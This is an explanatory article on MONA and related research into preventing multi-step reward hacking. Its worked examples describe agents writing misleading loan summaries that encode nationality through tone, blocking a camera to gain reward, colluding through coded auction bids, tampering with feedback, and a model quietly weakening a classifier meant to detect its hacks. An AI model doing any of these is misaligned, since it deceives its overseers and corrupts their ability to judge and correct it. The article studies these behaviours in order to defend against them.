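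With MONA, the fixed model earned about half as much reward as the agent when given the same summaries. For example, if the agent earned 0.4 by making 70% of decisions correctly, the fixed model earned about 0.2 by making 60% correctly. The MONA agent wrote neutral summaries and learned to use the facts in them in the second step.

For ordinary RL, the value started low and rose to about the same level by the end of training. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the agent first learned to write summaries that misled almost any reader, and later learned a better hack in which its two steps worked together. The early hack is closer to a single-step one, even though its reward arrived at the second step. A high value doesn't prove that an agent is hacking, since the honest MONA agent had one too. The evidence for coordination is that the value rose during ordinary RL while the agent was using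 nationality throughout.

MONA prevented both versions because the summary earned no credit for the decision in either one. But the experiment is a less pure example of a two-step plan than the paper's main results suggest.

### Blocking a camera

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, uses no language model. An agent pushes two boxes around a four-by-four grid and is meant to push only one of them into a hole in the bottom left corner. A camera points along the bottom row towards the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box falling in. The agent earns 1 point for every box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each step, up to a limit of 50 steps. It can earn almost twice as much by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole.

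The researchers imitated an overseer by first computing a policy that solves the task as intended. They then based approval of each action on the return that this policy could still expect afterwards. Lindner told Filan that such an overseer does not favour blocking the camera because the intended policy would never go on to push in a second box, so a blocked camera does not help it.

The main experiments used value iteration, the table-based method described above, which let the researchers set any horizon from one step to the full 50. With a horizon of one step and accurate approval, the agent pushed in one box and stopped. As the horizon grew, the agent began to block the camera when it started from positions where this took the fewest steps. With a long enough horizon, it blocked the camera regardless of where it started.

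The researchers then added random noise to the approval to represent an overseer who makes mistakes. In one version, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.9, almost as large as the reward for a box. An agent with a very short horizon often failed to solve the task, but a somewhat longer horizon compensated for the noise, and the agent could still perform well without hacking. Lindner recalled a safe range of roughly five to fifteen steps. Noise narrowed this range because it raised the shortest horizon at which the agent was competent but hardly changed the horizon at which it began to hack. Lindner had expected noise to do much more damage.

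This is encouraging for horizon limits in general, but less so for a horizon of exactly one. An overseer that judges actions poorly may need to let the agent plan several steps ahead, and would then have to guess how many steps a hack would take, a number the researchers could look up in the grid.

The researchers also tested the agent with no approval. It then needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it hacked less than an agent with very noisy approval. They take this as evidence that the short horizon keeps the agent safe, while approval helps it do the task well. The result also suggests that bad approval can be worse than none, presumably because random errors sometimes favour a step that sets up the hack.

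Larger grids made both honest work and hacking take longer, but the overall pattern stayed the same. In another version, the grid contained four partly transparent boxes, and the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes the hack required, the longer the horizon could be before hacking appeared.

The noise in these tests was random, which Lindner called a fairly benign kind of error. He thought systematic bias could be more serious. It is an open question whether real overseers have biases that happen to favour set-up steps. The simulated overseer in the grid could not have had such a bias before the noise was added, because the researchers derived its approval from a policy that never hacks.

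### The same grid with a neural network

Value iteration only works in small environments, so the researchers repeated the comparison with a neural network trained using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. They averaged ten runs for each method. With accurate approval, MONA learned to push in a single box, while ordinary RL learned to block the camera.

The final rates are available from the data that the team released. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports them as follows.

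| Method | Hacks the reward | Behaves as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

Heath took these figures from the original results and did not repeat the full training, so they are not an independent replication. His own experiments are about overseers that learn what to approve.

A short horizon removes the incentive to hack. It also changes what the agent tries, because an agent that learns good first steps spends less time in situations where hacking is possible. To separate these effects, Farquhar and colleagues started MONA training from a network that already blocked the camera every time. The agent unlearned the hack and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as it had needed from scratch. Farquhar and colleagues plot only the run with the highest observed reward out of three, and report that the others were similar.

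This is one of the strongest results in the paper because the agent was already using the hack, so the result cannot be due to the agent never finding it. The overseer still did not have to recognise the hack. However, the approval in this run was accurate, and the researchers report no equivalent test with a language model.

### An auction without a result

In the fourth environment, Auction, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Each agent had a limit for each auction and, if it won, earned the difference between its limit and the price. Each agent knew only its own limits, but in some versions the agents could send each other messages. The researchers set the limits so that each agent had the higher one in exactly half of the auctions.

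The researchers expected MONA, which learned from one auction at a time, to produce ordinary competition, with each agent starting low and bidding up to its limit. They expected ordinary RL, which learned from the whole series, to discover collusion. In each auction, the agent with the lower limit could let the other win for as little as a penny, and both would profit over the series.

MONA produced competition, but so did ordinary RL. The ordinary RL agents repeatedly tried to collude. They told each other their limits, hinted that they would not push hard in a given round, and opened with a fixed fraction of their limit. Some used a code in which an opening bid of 0.0001 meant a high limit and 0.01 a low one. Their rewards rose when they colluded, but they never settled on doing so. The researchers blame the learning set-up, which had to train several agents at once over much longer episodes.

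MONA can't be credited with preventing a hack that ordinary RL didn't learn either, but the null result does show how selective the successful demonstrations are. Farquhar and colleagues write that they went to considerable trouble to make hacking appear with simple training and to make it easy to observe. In early versions of the coding task, the model tried to hack so rarely that both methods learned safe behaviour. The experiments show what MONA does when ordinary RL hacks, but not how often ordinary RL would hack in practice.

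### Two steps and an older model

The language experiments have only two steps, the fewest a multi-step hack can have. This leaves no intermediate horizon to test between MONA's and ordinary RL's, and the overseer has only one preparatory action to judge. A software agent may take hundreds of actions over several hours, and its overseer would have to approve each action, or each block of actions, without seeing the outcome. The grid experiment has longer episodes, but its overseer relies on a correct solution the researchers computed in advance.

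Lindner told Filan that the team had not achieved the very realistic demonstrations it had hoped for. He acknowledged that nobody trying to improve a coding agent would set up the task as they had. The team had started with more complex environments, but the language models of the time did not explore sensibly enough for training over many steps to work. This was a problem with reinforcement learning in general, not with MONA.

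A reader of the researchers' post asked for tests on tasks that had not been chosen for being hackable. Shah replied that the team also wanted such tests and that they had probably become more feasible, but that the core team had moved on to other work. He hoped others would run them.

No published work appears to test MONA on a language model from 2025 or 2026, and Heath's follow-up uses the original grid. This is a serious gap because agents have changed a great deal since Gemini 1.5 Flash. Many models now reason at length before they act, and training often rewards only the final result. Lindner was especially interested in whether this combination leads models to write misleading reasoning that helps them earn the reward later, which would resemble the loan hack on a larger scale.

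*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) supports the premise that reinforcement learning can make hacking more common. It tests language models on tasks in which they use tools over many steps, and compares two closely related models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on identical tasks. R1-Zero, which had additional reinforcement learning, hacked at a substantially higher rate. However, the benchmark does not vary the optimization horizon, and its proposed defence is to close loopholes in the environment.

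The closest evidence about how training assigns credit comes from work on process reward models, which score the individual steps of a model's reasoning. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, reports a finding that adding up future scores is a primary cause of hacking against these models. Giving each step the lowest future score instead of the sum substantially reduced the hacking. In the cleaning example, oiling the lens and skipping the dust would then be worth 6, the lowest mark of the afternoon, and honest cleaning would be worth 7. Like a one-step horizon, this rule fails if the owner mistakes the oiling for maintenance and gives it an 8. The lowest mark of the dishonest afternoon is then 8, which is higher than the 7 for honest cleaning.

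## What must the approval signal leave out?

Later rewards can re-enter one-step training through the approval signal, for instance if an overseer waits to see how the program scores before grading the tests. Approval has to be based on predicted consequences and exclude observed results, and some methods of producing it that look reasonable don't meet this requirement.

### Approval-directed agents

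Before MONA, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed *approval-directed agents* in 2014 as an alternative to agents that pursue a goal. His essay, also published on Arbital as *Approval directed agents*, describes a human, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh is supposed to rate actions by the consequences he expects, so Arthur's behaviour can serve long-term ends by relying on Hugh's foresight.

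This limits the agent. In chess, Arthur plays the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the moves that win. Christiano accepted this limit because a mistake in a goal can be much worse than a mistake in a rating. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the fault from the people who could correct it. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, he only gets a half-hearted agent, and he will soon notice. Christiano's one exception was an overseer who deliberately approves of actions that conceal the mistake. An overseer who approves a set-up step, such as oiling the lens, might help conceal a mistake without meaning to.

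*“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, a later post about Christiano's work, gives honesty as an example. An approval-directed agent would not lie to its supervisors, because they would not want it to. The post adds that this sounds much simpler than it is.

The ratings have to reflect how much is at stake. In another of Christiano's examples, Arthur must decide whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. It believes that Hugh knows whether the bridge will hold. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur crosses. Suppose instead that Hugh would give a detour 0.9 and driving onto a collapsing bridge −100 (both numbers are invented). The expected rating for crossing is then 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, so Arthur takes the detour.

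### Approval without a short horizon

Christiano's agent compares single actions, so a one-step horizon is part of the definition. In reinforcement learning, however, a developer can reward every step for looking sensible and still train the agent on the sum of the rewards. In their post about the MONA paper, Farquhar and colleagues therefore distinguish two sources of foresight. *Foresight via reward* comes from an overseer who gives more reward to actions that seem useful for later. *Foresight via optimization* comes from training that credits an action with the rewards that followed it. In the comments, Shah called the choice of feedback and the choice of horizon "semi-orthogonal", meaning that a designer can largely choose one without fixing the other.

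The experiments provide some evidence about all four combinations.

| | Approval based on foresight | Feedback that depends on outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| **Whole-episode horizon** | Ordinary RL learned the hack in both language environments, despite rewards for good tests and neutral summaries | In the camera grid without approval, blocking the camera earns the highest return |
| **One-step horizon** | MONA did not learn the multi-step hack in any of the three main environments | The agent learned the hack when a frozen model's loan decisions supplied the approval |

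Step rewards alone did not protect ordinary RL because the agent was still trained to maximise total reward. Farquhar and colleagues explain that such an agent learns a process that looks good and leads to a high final reward, and a hack the overseer can't recognise meets both conditions.

The step rewards in these experiments were weak, however, and a large enough penalty on the set-up step would also prevent the hack under ordinary RL. But to choose the penalty, the designers would have to know how much reward the agent could gain from the hack, and they can't know this if they haven't recognised the hack.

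### Letting a frozen model finish the task

One way to try to make approval more accurate is to have another model finish the task and score the result. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan environment. The agent under training wrote the summary, and a frozen model read it and decided on the loan. The reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. The agent kept its one-step horizon and had nothing to gain from coordinating with its own later decisions.

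The agent still learned the hack quickly. It conveyed the applicant's nationality through the tone of the summary, and the frozen model's decisions followed the tone. The researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, as they had in the main experiment, and confirmed that it affected the decisions.

Tone works well for this because the reader doesn't need to know a code. A transcript from the ordinary RL agent in the main experiment shows how small the differences can be. One applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When she was Welsh, the agent described this as "a very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers made her English and changed nothing else, it wrote that her expenses left "very little disposable income" and that the margin needed careful consideration. In another case, the agent made a fairly good application look doubtful by pointing out that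 the credit history was missing, although none of the applications included one. The instructions for the loan decision warned that the summary might contain opinions and asked for an independent judgement, but a reader who sees only the summary has little basis for one.

In terms of the general condition, the score u for the set-up step included the later gain G. Freezing the second model removed the agent's incentive to cooperate with its future self, but the agent still had an incentive to steer the frozen model.

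The overseer must not base approval on an action's results, even when someone other than the agent produces them. This also rules out several automatic methods that score steps by working backwards from the final result. The overseer may still use predictions, however much work goes into them, so it could commission a forecasting exercise or spend thousands of hours researching a single action. The agent may also explain why its action is a good idea, although this gives it more opportunity to win approval by persuasion within one step.

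The rule has a drawback, because seeing outcomes can help an overseer correct mistakes. Farquhar and colleagues cite a 2025 proposal by Liang and others to reduce flattery by showing raters a simulation of the consequences of an AI system's answer. This may help against flattery, which is a single-step hack, but it also gives the agent credit for consequences. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to keep outcomes hidden and deal with flattery by other means.

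### Six ways to construct approval

The paper lists six ways to construct approval, roughly from safest to least safe. The cleaning robot can illustrate what each would let through.

In the safest version, the owner imagines taking over after the robot's action and approves of the action only if it would help them finish the job. Oiling the lens earns no approval, because an oily lens doesn't help someone who intends to dust. The drawback is that the robot gets no credit for good preparation that only it could use.

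The owner can instead predict how useful the action will be if the robot carries on, without seeing what it does next. This allows a wider range of plans, because people can often judge a plan they could not have devised or carried out. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be the right choice in many cases, and report using it in their main experiments. The owner will approve a set-up step if they overrate it, for instance by mistaking the wiping for maintenance.

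The owner can also leave the prediction to somebody more capable, such as a research team or a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out according to what happens. The robot's plans then have to make sense only to the predictor. But the predictor may be judging only what will earn high marks, rather than what the owner cares about.

In the remaining options, the owner tries out the rest of the job instead of predicting how it will go. The owner could take over after the robot's action, clean the other rooms in a simulator or in the real flat, and use the resulting marks as approval. If the owner dusts every room, oiling the lens leads to a total of 34 and honest cleaning to 35, so the robot learns to leave the lens alone. But suppose the owner looks through the robot's camera to decide which rooms need dusting. The oily lens shows no dust, so the owner skips all four rooms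 and the total for oiling rises to 42. Without realising it, the owner has completed the hack, as the frozen model did in the loan experiment.

The approval in the camera grid is arguably another example of this construction. It was safe because the policy it was based on would never push in a second box. The construction's safety therefore depends on how easily the agent can influence whoever finishes the task.

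The robot could also finish the task itself in a simulator while the owner judges the consequences. This creates much the same incentives as ordinary RL if the simulator is perfect, but the robot has no incentive to exploit anything an imperfect simulator leaves out. If the simulator doesn't model a film of oil, for example, oiling the lens earns no reward. Farquhar and colleagues consider this better than nothing, but say a designer could just as well use ordinary RL inside the simulator.

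At the end of the list, the owner lets the robot finish in the real flat, looks at the marks, and credits each action exactly as ordinary RL would. Approval then equals the expected discounted return from the remaining steps. Adding the immediate reward gives the quantity ordinary RL maximizes, so the one-step horizon makes no difference.

Farquhar and colleagues prove in the paper's appendix that if approval equals the expected return of the best possible continuation, one-step training produces a policy that is optimal for the original reward. They present this as proof that MONA can, in principle, find an optimal policy for any task. But if a hack earns the highest return, the optimal policy is to hack, and training on this approval signal would teach the agent to do so.

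The order of the list is based mostly on argument. The loan experiment tested one of the outcome-based options, and Farquhar and colleagues leave the rest of the range to future work.

Outcomes can also influence approval through the overseer's training. A commenter on the researchers' post suggested having a weaker, trusted model judge a stronger model's ideas while learning over time which ideas work. The reply was that a weaker model trained to succeed at the task would learn to accept whatever the stronger model advised, and would no longer constrain it. A human overseer could make the same mistake. If the owner notices that the photographs are excellent on afternoons when the lens is wiped, and starts to rate wiping higher, later rewards are influencing the approval again.

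### The overseer in the middle

An overseer who never observes an outcome can still encourage a reward hack by predicting the outcome. Filan raised this with Lindner, building on Richard Ngo's 2020 critique of myopic training. The danger arises when the overseer correctly foresees that a set-up step will lead to high reward, but not the dishonest way the agent will earn it, and so gives the step extra credit. An overseer who doesn't foresee the high reward gives the step no extra credit, and one who foresees both the reward and the dishonesty disapproves.

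In the example with the tests, if the overseer adds a forecast of the program's mark to the mark for the tests, the thorough tests get 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 and the trivial ones get 0.8 + 1.0 = 1.8, so one-step training favours the trivial tests. If the overseer makes no forecast, the marks are 0.9 and 0.8, and training favours the thorough tests. It also favours them if the overseer adds the forecast but understands why the program will pass the trivial tests and deducts, say, 0.5 for that, because the trivial tests then get 1.3 against 1.5 for the thorough ones.

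Partial foresight can be enough to cause the problem. If the overseer's approval includes a share k of the later gain, one-step training favours the set-up step when

kG > h − u.

This is the condition for ordinary RL with k in place of the discount factor γ. In the example, the agent learns the trivial tests once k exceeds a quarter. Training therefore becomes less safe if the overseer gets better at forecasting rewards but no better at understanding where they come from.

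A prediction market could easily have this problem. Farquhar and colleagues imagine a market that forecasts how well each loan summary will do. Some traders may notice that the summary hides the applicant's nationality, and they can profit by betting on a high reward. They have no reason to mention that the designers would object. The price rises, the overseer approves of the summary, and the agent learns to hide nationality without the overseer knowing. Asking the market whether the designers would object doesn't obviously help, because someone would have to find out the answer before the bets could pay out.

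Lindner accepted that a market could fail in this way. He said it might still work if every trader were as unaware of the hack as the overseer, but a few traders who spotted the hack could be enough to make the market fail. For an individual overseer, he thought the two harmless cases were more likely than the middle one. In the middle case, the overseer would have to predict the future very well without realising that the path to it was bad, and Lindner could not think of convincing stories in which this happened.

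Filan's best counterexample was an agent that hands the work to another optimizer, which could be a computer program, a company or another person. The overseer sees that the instructions specify the right result and correctly expects the optimizer to deliver it, but can't work out how. The overseer could refuse to approve of any new optimizer, but optimizers are hard to recognise, and Filan pointed out that even talking to friends amounts to setting one up.

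Lindner replied that the overseer in this story has brought the outcome reward forward by approving of anything that optimizes for the right result. He called this the key problem in choosing an approval signal and said the team had no general answer to it. His reply about individual overseers is plausible when one person judges small, concrete actions, but weaker when the action is to delegate, since people often delegate because they expect a good result and don't want to work out the details.

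Imagining an action's consequences still has one advantage over waiting for them: the overseer can judge the action before it affects their judgment. Filan described an agent that makes chemicals and happens to produce a mildly toxic one that makes the overseer woozy and inclined to approve. Lindner said an overseer who saw this in a simulation beforehand would be more suspicious than one who gave a reward after taking the chemical.

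### Feedback that the agent can alter

Even if the overseer judges every action correctly, the agent may be able to alter the feedback before it reaches the training algorithm. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind, 2020) models the feedback the algorithm receives as δ(s, a) + c, where δ(s, a) is the overseer's true approval of action a in situation s, and c is the amount by which the agent's action has shifted the feedback.

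A short horizon does not solve this problem, because tampering raises the robot's mark within the same step. Suppose that honest work deserves a 7, and that the robot can also press a button that adds 5 to any mark the owner sends. Pressing the button deserves a 3, but the button raises that to an 8. Since 8 is higher than 7, one-step training teaches the robot to press it.

Uesato and colleagues propose a remedy called *decoupled approval*, in which the policy produces two actions independently at each step. The agent carries out one, and the overseer rates the other, which they call the query. Training then uses the rating to make the query more or less likely. The table shows the marks recorded in each case.

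| | Owner rates honest work | Owner rates pressing the button |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot works honestly** | 7 | 3 |
| **Robot presses the button** | 12 | 8 |

Standard training compares only the 7 with the 8, because the robot always gets a rating for what it has just done. Decoupled approval uses all four cells, and in each row honest work scores 4 points higher than pressing the button. Pressing the button raises the ratings of both actions equally, so it gives neither an advantage.

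The proof for policy-gradient training uses the same reasoning. The expected update is the average of (δ + c) × ∇log π(k | s), where k is the query and ∇log π(k | s) is the change to the policy's parameters that makes k more likely. Since the agent chooses its action and the query independently, the term containing c equals the average of c multiplied by the average of ∇log π(k | s). That second average is always zero because the probabilities of all possible queries add up to one. The expected update is therefore the same as it would be with uncorrupted approval.

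Decoupled approval, like MONA, does not require the overseer to recognise tampering. Uesato and colleagues tested it in REALab, a 3D simulation for studying tampering, with an approval signal that contained no information about tampering. Standard agents tampered with their feedback, while agents with decoupled approval avoided this and still performed the task well. However, a version for Q-learning, which estimates a value for each action, must correct for how often each query comes up. Otherwise, training can converge on tampering.

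The guarantee assumes that tampering shifts the marks for all queries by the same amount. If the button added 5 only when the owner was rating the button, honest work would always get 7, while pressing the button would get 3 + 5p on average, where p is how often the robot presses it. Training would discourage pressing the button when p was below 0.8 and encourage it when p was above 0.8. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic forms of tampering do not fit their assumption. No method can handle all of them, because if an agent replaces every mark with the same number, there is nothing to learn from.

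Decoupled approval and MONA address different weaknesses. Uesato and colleagues assume an overseer who knows the environment well enough that the most approved action at each step also leads to the best long-term result. They worry that the agent will falsify the overseer's judgement. MONA is meant for an overseer whose judgement is unreliable over many steps, but under Theorem 3.1 the agent still has an incentive to influence the approval. The two methods could perhaps be combined, but only for approval, because the environment gives no immediate reward for an action the agent didn't take.

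A simpler protection is for the overseer to rate each action before the agent carries it out. Uesato and colleagues use this procedure to explain their method but consider it impractical because a person would have to respond at every step. With decoupling, the overseer can review the queries later.

### Seeing the next state

The overseer can safely know the results of earlier actions. They are part of the current situation, and approval for the next action can't change the credit for previous ones. When a reader asked how MONA would train an agent to use a computer, Shah recommended also letting the overseer see the immediate result of each action, mostly because it seems safe and should prevent simple errors.

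Shah's example was an agent that clicks on "Menu" while booking a table at a restaurant. An inattentive overseer might approve of the click, but would be less likely to after seeing the page it opened. An overseer who judged the click without seeing that page would still see it at the next step and approve of going back. The agent might be somewhat inefficient, but Shah did not expect it to be useless.

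This is consistent with Theorem 3.1, under which a MONA agent already has an incentive to control the state its action directly produces. But it leaves the approval open to the kind of tampering that Uesato and colleagues describe, because an action can now improve its own rating by changing what the overseer sees. How much this matters depends on how much the agent can do in one step. Shah also suggested that a step could contain about 100 clicks if single clicks were too small a unit, and the overseer learns much more about outcomes from the result of 100 clicks than from the result of one.

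### Approval from a learned model

In practice, much of the approval would have to come from a trained model, because people can't rate every action. In the camera grid, MONA's success came from approval that the researchers had calculated exactly. Heath ran a small pilot in the same grid with learned approval instead.

Heath trained two simple classifiers on situations and actions sampled from the grid. One estimated the probability that the agent was behaving as intended, and the other estimated the probability that it was hacking. The difference between these probabilities served as approval. The pilot also tested exact, noisy and deliberately misspecified approval, and varied the horizon and the amount of data for the classifiers.

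None of the runs with learned approval hacked as heavily as ordinary RL. The agent in the best run, which used a one-step horizon, never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for exact approval. Its average true return was −0.363. An agent that did nothing useful for all 50 steps would score −0.5, so this agent probably did nothing useful in most episodes.

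Heath trained for only 768 to 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and ran most configurations only once. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, and that longer training could produce competent behaviour or renewed hacking. The pilot therefore can't show whether the approval guides the agent safely or is too weak to teach it anything.

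The classifiers also needed labelled examples of hacking, which the researchers could provide because they knew the hack in the grid in advance. An overseer who can't detect the hack would have no such labels. A more relevant test would train the approval model only on judgements from people who don't know about the hack, then train the agent long enough to exploit their mistakes. Heath proposes longer runs, as well as tests of approval based on simulated outcomes, which the pilot did not cover.

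## Does short-sighted training produce a short-sighted agent?

Even if an overseer's approval excludes everything it should, the overseer may not know what the trained agent is trying to achieve. The optimization horizon describes how training assigns credit, not how the trained agent chooses its actions. The agent may think many steps ahead and care about later outcomes even though training never credited an action with a later reward.

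MONA even gives the agent a reason to think ahead. The owner of the cleaning robot approves of fetching the vacuum cleaner because it will help in later rooms, so a robot that understands what those rooms require can predict the owner's approval better than one that doesn't. Theorem 3.1 covers only policies that are optimal for the one-step objective, so it doesn't rule out longer-term aims.

### Ngo's case against myopic training

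Richard Ngo drew this distinction in his 2020 critique of myopic training. He considered agents that learn with a discount factor of zero from an approval function M(s, a), which scores action a in situation s without considering what happens next. He argued that such training makes the overseer's job much harder for no clear safety benefit.

The overseer's job is harder because approval requires the human, rather than the agent, to predict an action's consequences. Ngo's example is an agent that sends an email. In ordinary RL, an overseer who can't tell whether the email was a good idea can give it 0 and wait for the response before giving a high or low reward, and training attributes that reward to the earlier decision to send the email. Under myopic training, the overseer has to judge the email immediately. Ngo thought the overseer would need to be more intelligent than the agent, perhaps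 much more. A simple program can reward a Go agent for winning, but scoring AlphaGo's moves one by one would have required someone who already understood each move's advantages.

Ngo also argued that approval and reward can be converted into each other. Let Q\*(s, a) be the return from taking action a and then acting as well as possible. Approval equal to Q\* gives a one-step learner the same ideal policy as ordinary RL, as the MONA paper also proves. Conversely, every approval function M is the Q\* of some reward function, namely

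R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ maxₐ′ M(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next situation and the maximum is the highest approval available there. The formula deducts in advance whatever the agent could collect at the next step.

The earlier example with the tests shows how this works, again without discounting.

| | Approval for the tests | Best mark for the program | Converted reward for the tests | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
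| Thorough tests | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Trivial tests | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.2 | 0.8 |

With the converted rewards, even whole-episode training favours the thorough tests, because the deduction exactly cancels the later gain. But the designers need to know that gain to set the deduction, just as they would to set a large enough penalty. If nobody has realised that trivial tests let a program score 1.0, they may deduct 0.6 in both cases. The trivial tests then receive a reward of 0.2 and lead to a return of 1.2, so whole-episode training favours the hack again. One-step training on the original approval doesn't require the designers to know the later gain.

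Ngo acknowledged that the conversion is not always straightforward, for instance when there are too many actions to check. He expected that anyone who could calculate a good approval function could also find a nearly equivalent reward. That is plausible if the overseer knows what each action leads to, but an overseer who can't detect the hack lacks this knowledge.

Ngo's conclusion about the agent's thinking holds even if the conversion is hard. If planning helps an ordinary agent find situations with high rewards, it also helps a one-step agent work out which actions have a high Q\*. Both kinds of training therefore reward the same kinds of thinking, so myopic training need not produce *myopic cognition*, by which he meant not choosing actions directly for their long-term consequences. He added that nobody had specified this idea well, and that whatever it meant, non-myopic training might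 produce it equally well.

### Shah's reply

Shah, later senior author on the MONA paper, agreed with much of this in the comments. He accepted that approval is a significant handicap if people can specify rewards correctly, and that perfect approval could be turned into perfect reward. He also agreed that myopic training is not particularly likely to produce myopic cognition in a generally intelligent system, and he did not count such cognition among the major benefits of myopic training.

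He argued that small errors in reward can give catastrophic behaviour a high score, while small errors in approval are unlikely to. Most simple rewards favour acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown, because these help with almost any goal. An overseer would approve of such steps only if they thought them right. Shah gave the example of a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to go round in circles, which a person approving each action would not have approved of.

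Ngo replied that if an overseer approves of whatever it expects to produce more berries, a berry-collecting agent will learn to seek resources and power just as it would if it earned a point per berry. Shah replied that the overseer would disapprove if it saw the agent trying to take over the world. Ngo pointed out that an overseer who notices this can also penalise it through rewards. They agreed that they mainly disagreed about whether people can judge an action without estimating its consequences. Shah thought people mostly rely on habits and rules of thumb, and that most people wouldn't need to work out the outcomes to reject killing one person and using the organs to save five.

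This exchange doesn't quite settle the case of an undetectable hack, because in Shah's example the overseer sees the takeover attempt. If the overseer sees nothing wrong, approval protects against the hack only to the extent that the overseer gives no extra credit for steps with no evident purpose.

Ngo doubted that a capable agent's overseer could stay ignorant in this way. He imagined an agent that writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time and plans to include pro-AI propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book. If it predicts the text in enough detail to judge the plan, the predicted propaganda may influence it to give the first paragraph slightly more reward. Predictions too vague to have this effect would also be too vague for the overseer to reward skilled long-term work. For example, the overseer of a rocket-building agent must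 know months in advance which nuts and bolts the rocket will need. Ngo thought it unlikely that predictions could be good enough for engineering but too poor to reproduce persuasive text.

Shah had also suggested that the overseer could watch a whole episode before approving each action in it. Ngo answered that this would restore the incentive for manipulation over many steps, because an overseer who was fooled at the end would approve of every action that led there. MONA's rule against outcome-dependent approval is consistent with Ngo's answer, and the loan experiment with a frozen model supports it.

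Ngo agreed with Evan Hubinger that his own argument about manipulation doesn't cover an agent that learns to copy what the overseer would have done, because nobody judges that agent's actions by their predicted effects. But he doubted that such agents would be competitive. He also said he would think better of myopic training if ordinary RL turned out to be bad at assigning credit over long periods, and he was interested in adding some myopic supervision to a largely non-myopic process.

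Shah's most important concession was that he saw no reason to expect myopic training to work much better than ordinary RL when the agent is more capable than its overseer. Developers would then be relying on the agent to generalise well beyond what the overseer can judge. He was counting on methods such as debate to keep the overseer ahead of the agent.

What counts as a small error also matters. Ngo argued that one small fault in how the overseer forms its judgements can distort its approval in many situations. Another participant in the discussion suggested that independent errors would do little harm, but that a wrong conclusion that fed into many later judgements could do a lot. The camera grid tested only independent errors.

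Later evidence fits Ngo's view of tampering less well. He thought an agent was very unlikely to stumble on a way to alter its own training code, so an agent that found one must already have wanted to tamper, though he called this reasoning very speculative. OpenAI's training rewarded unauthorised probing, which is far less serious than rewriting the training code but shows that training can accidentally reinforce the early stages of tampering.

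### One behaviour, several possible motives

Recent work has shifted focus from the training signal to the motives that could produce high-scoring behaviour. The *behavioral selection model*, proposed in December 2025, treats training as a process that selects among "cognitive patterns", the internal tendencies that drive a model's actions. The follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, explains that a pattern is more likely to drive behaviour after training if the actions it produces cause training to keep it.

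In the model, three kinds of pattern can do equally well in training. *Fitness-seekers* want high reward, or something closely tied to being selected by the training process. *Schemers* have a different long-term goal and behave well in training so that they can pursue it later. *Kludges* are collections of specific habits that happened to score well.

Suppose one-step training has produced a robot that leaves its lens alone. It may have learned a habit of not touching the camera, or it may want the best mark for the current room. It may also want something the owner would never agree to, and be waiting until nobody is checking. In each case it earns a 7 in the hall, so training can't distinguish these robots by their marks.

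The horizon still affects which motives do well. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, from January 2026, compares a model that wants reward for the whole episode with one that wants only the credit training will give to its current action. Language models commonly receive a single reward at the end of an episode, and every action gets credit for it, so the two motives lead to the same behaviour. Under MONA they lead to different behaviour, because a robot that cares about the afternoon's total will give up a mark in the hall to gain more later, while a robot that cares only about the current action's credit will not. One-step training therefore favours caring only about the current action's credit. Redwood Research adds that MONA does not necessarily produce this motive, since the result could also be a kludge.

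A general motive has an advantage over a collection of habits when it applies to many tasks. *Physics of RL* presents a mathematical toy model in which more diverse training makes reasoning about reward more likely to emerge. The rarer such reasoning is at the start, the more diversity it needs to prevail. If real training works like this, developers who apply one-step training to a wide range of tasks may be more likely to get an agent that pursues approval itself. That agent would have narrower aims than one that pursues the return, but it would still look for ways to please the overseer.

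Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, a 2026 follow-up, describes current models' misalignment as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly similar to fitness-seeking. It also argues that fitness-seekers are in many ways safer than schemers.

### Aims from earlier training

What a language model learns before one-step training may lead it to care about reward beyond the current episode. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* (2026) considers how this could happen in models that pursue reward for its own sake. Pretraining texts often refer to an AI system by one name, as though all its running copies were a single individual, and developers may then train a consistent character into the model. If such a model starts to pursue reward, it may pursue it for every copy that shares its weights, even though training credits only the current episode.

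The post gives one piece of evidence, which it calls weak. Researchers trained a model to exhibit reward hacking, then asked it to write instructions for a classifier that detects reward hacking. In its reasoning, the model looked for subtle ways to weaken the classifier, although nobody was going to use it in that episode.

Whether reinforcement learning removes aims that extend beyond the current episode depends on whether they lower the model's reward. They can do so when a model is rewarded in a separate episode, called a "confession", for honestly reporting what it did earlier. A model that wants to protect future rewards may hide a hack so that developers don't patch it, and will then score lower on the confession. If episodes never affect one another, the aim may not lower reward, and it can persist without the model having to hide it.

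If caring about more than the current episode lowers a model's reward during training, the model could lose that wider aim, or it could learn not to act on it during training in order to keep it. For near-future models that pursue reward, the post tentatively puts 55% on their caring only about the current episode, 25% on their caring about more and protecting this aim, and 20% on their caring about more without protecting it. These odds are one researcher's judgements, based partly on the view that near-future models will not be very good at protecting their aims.

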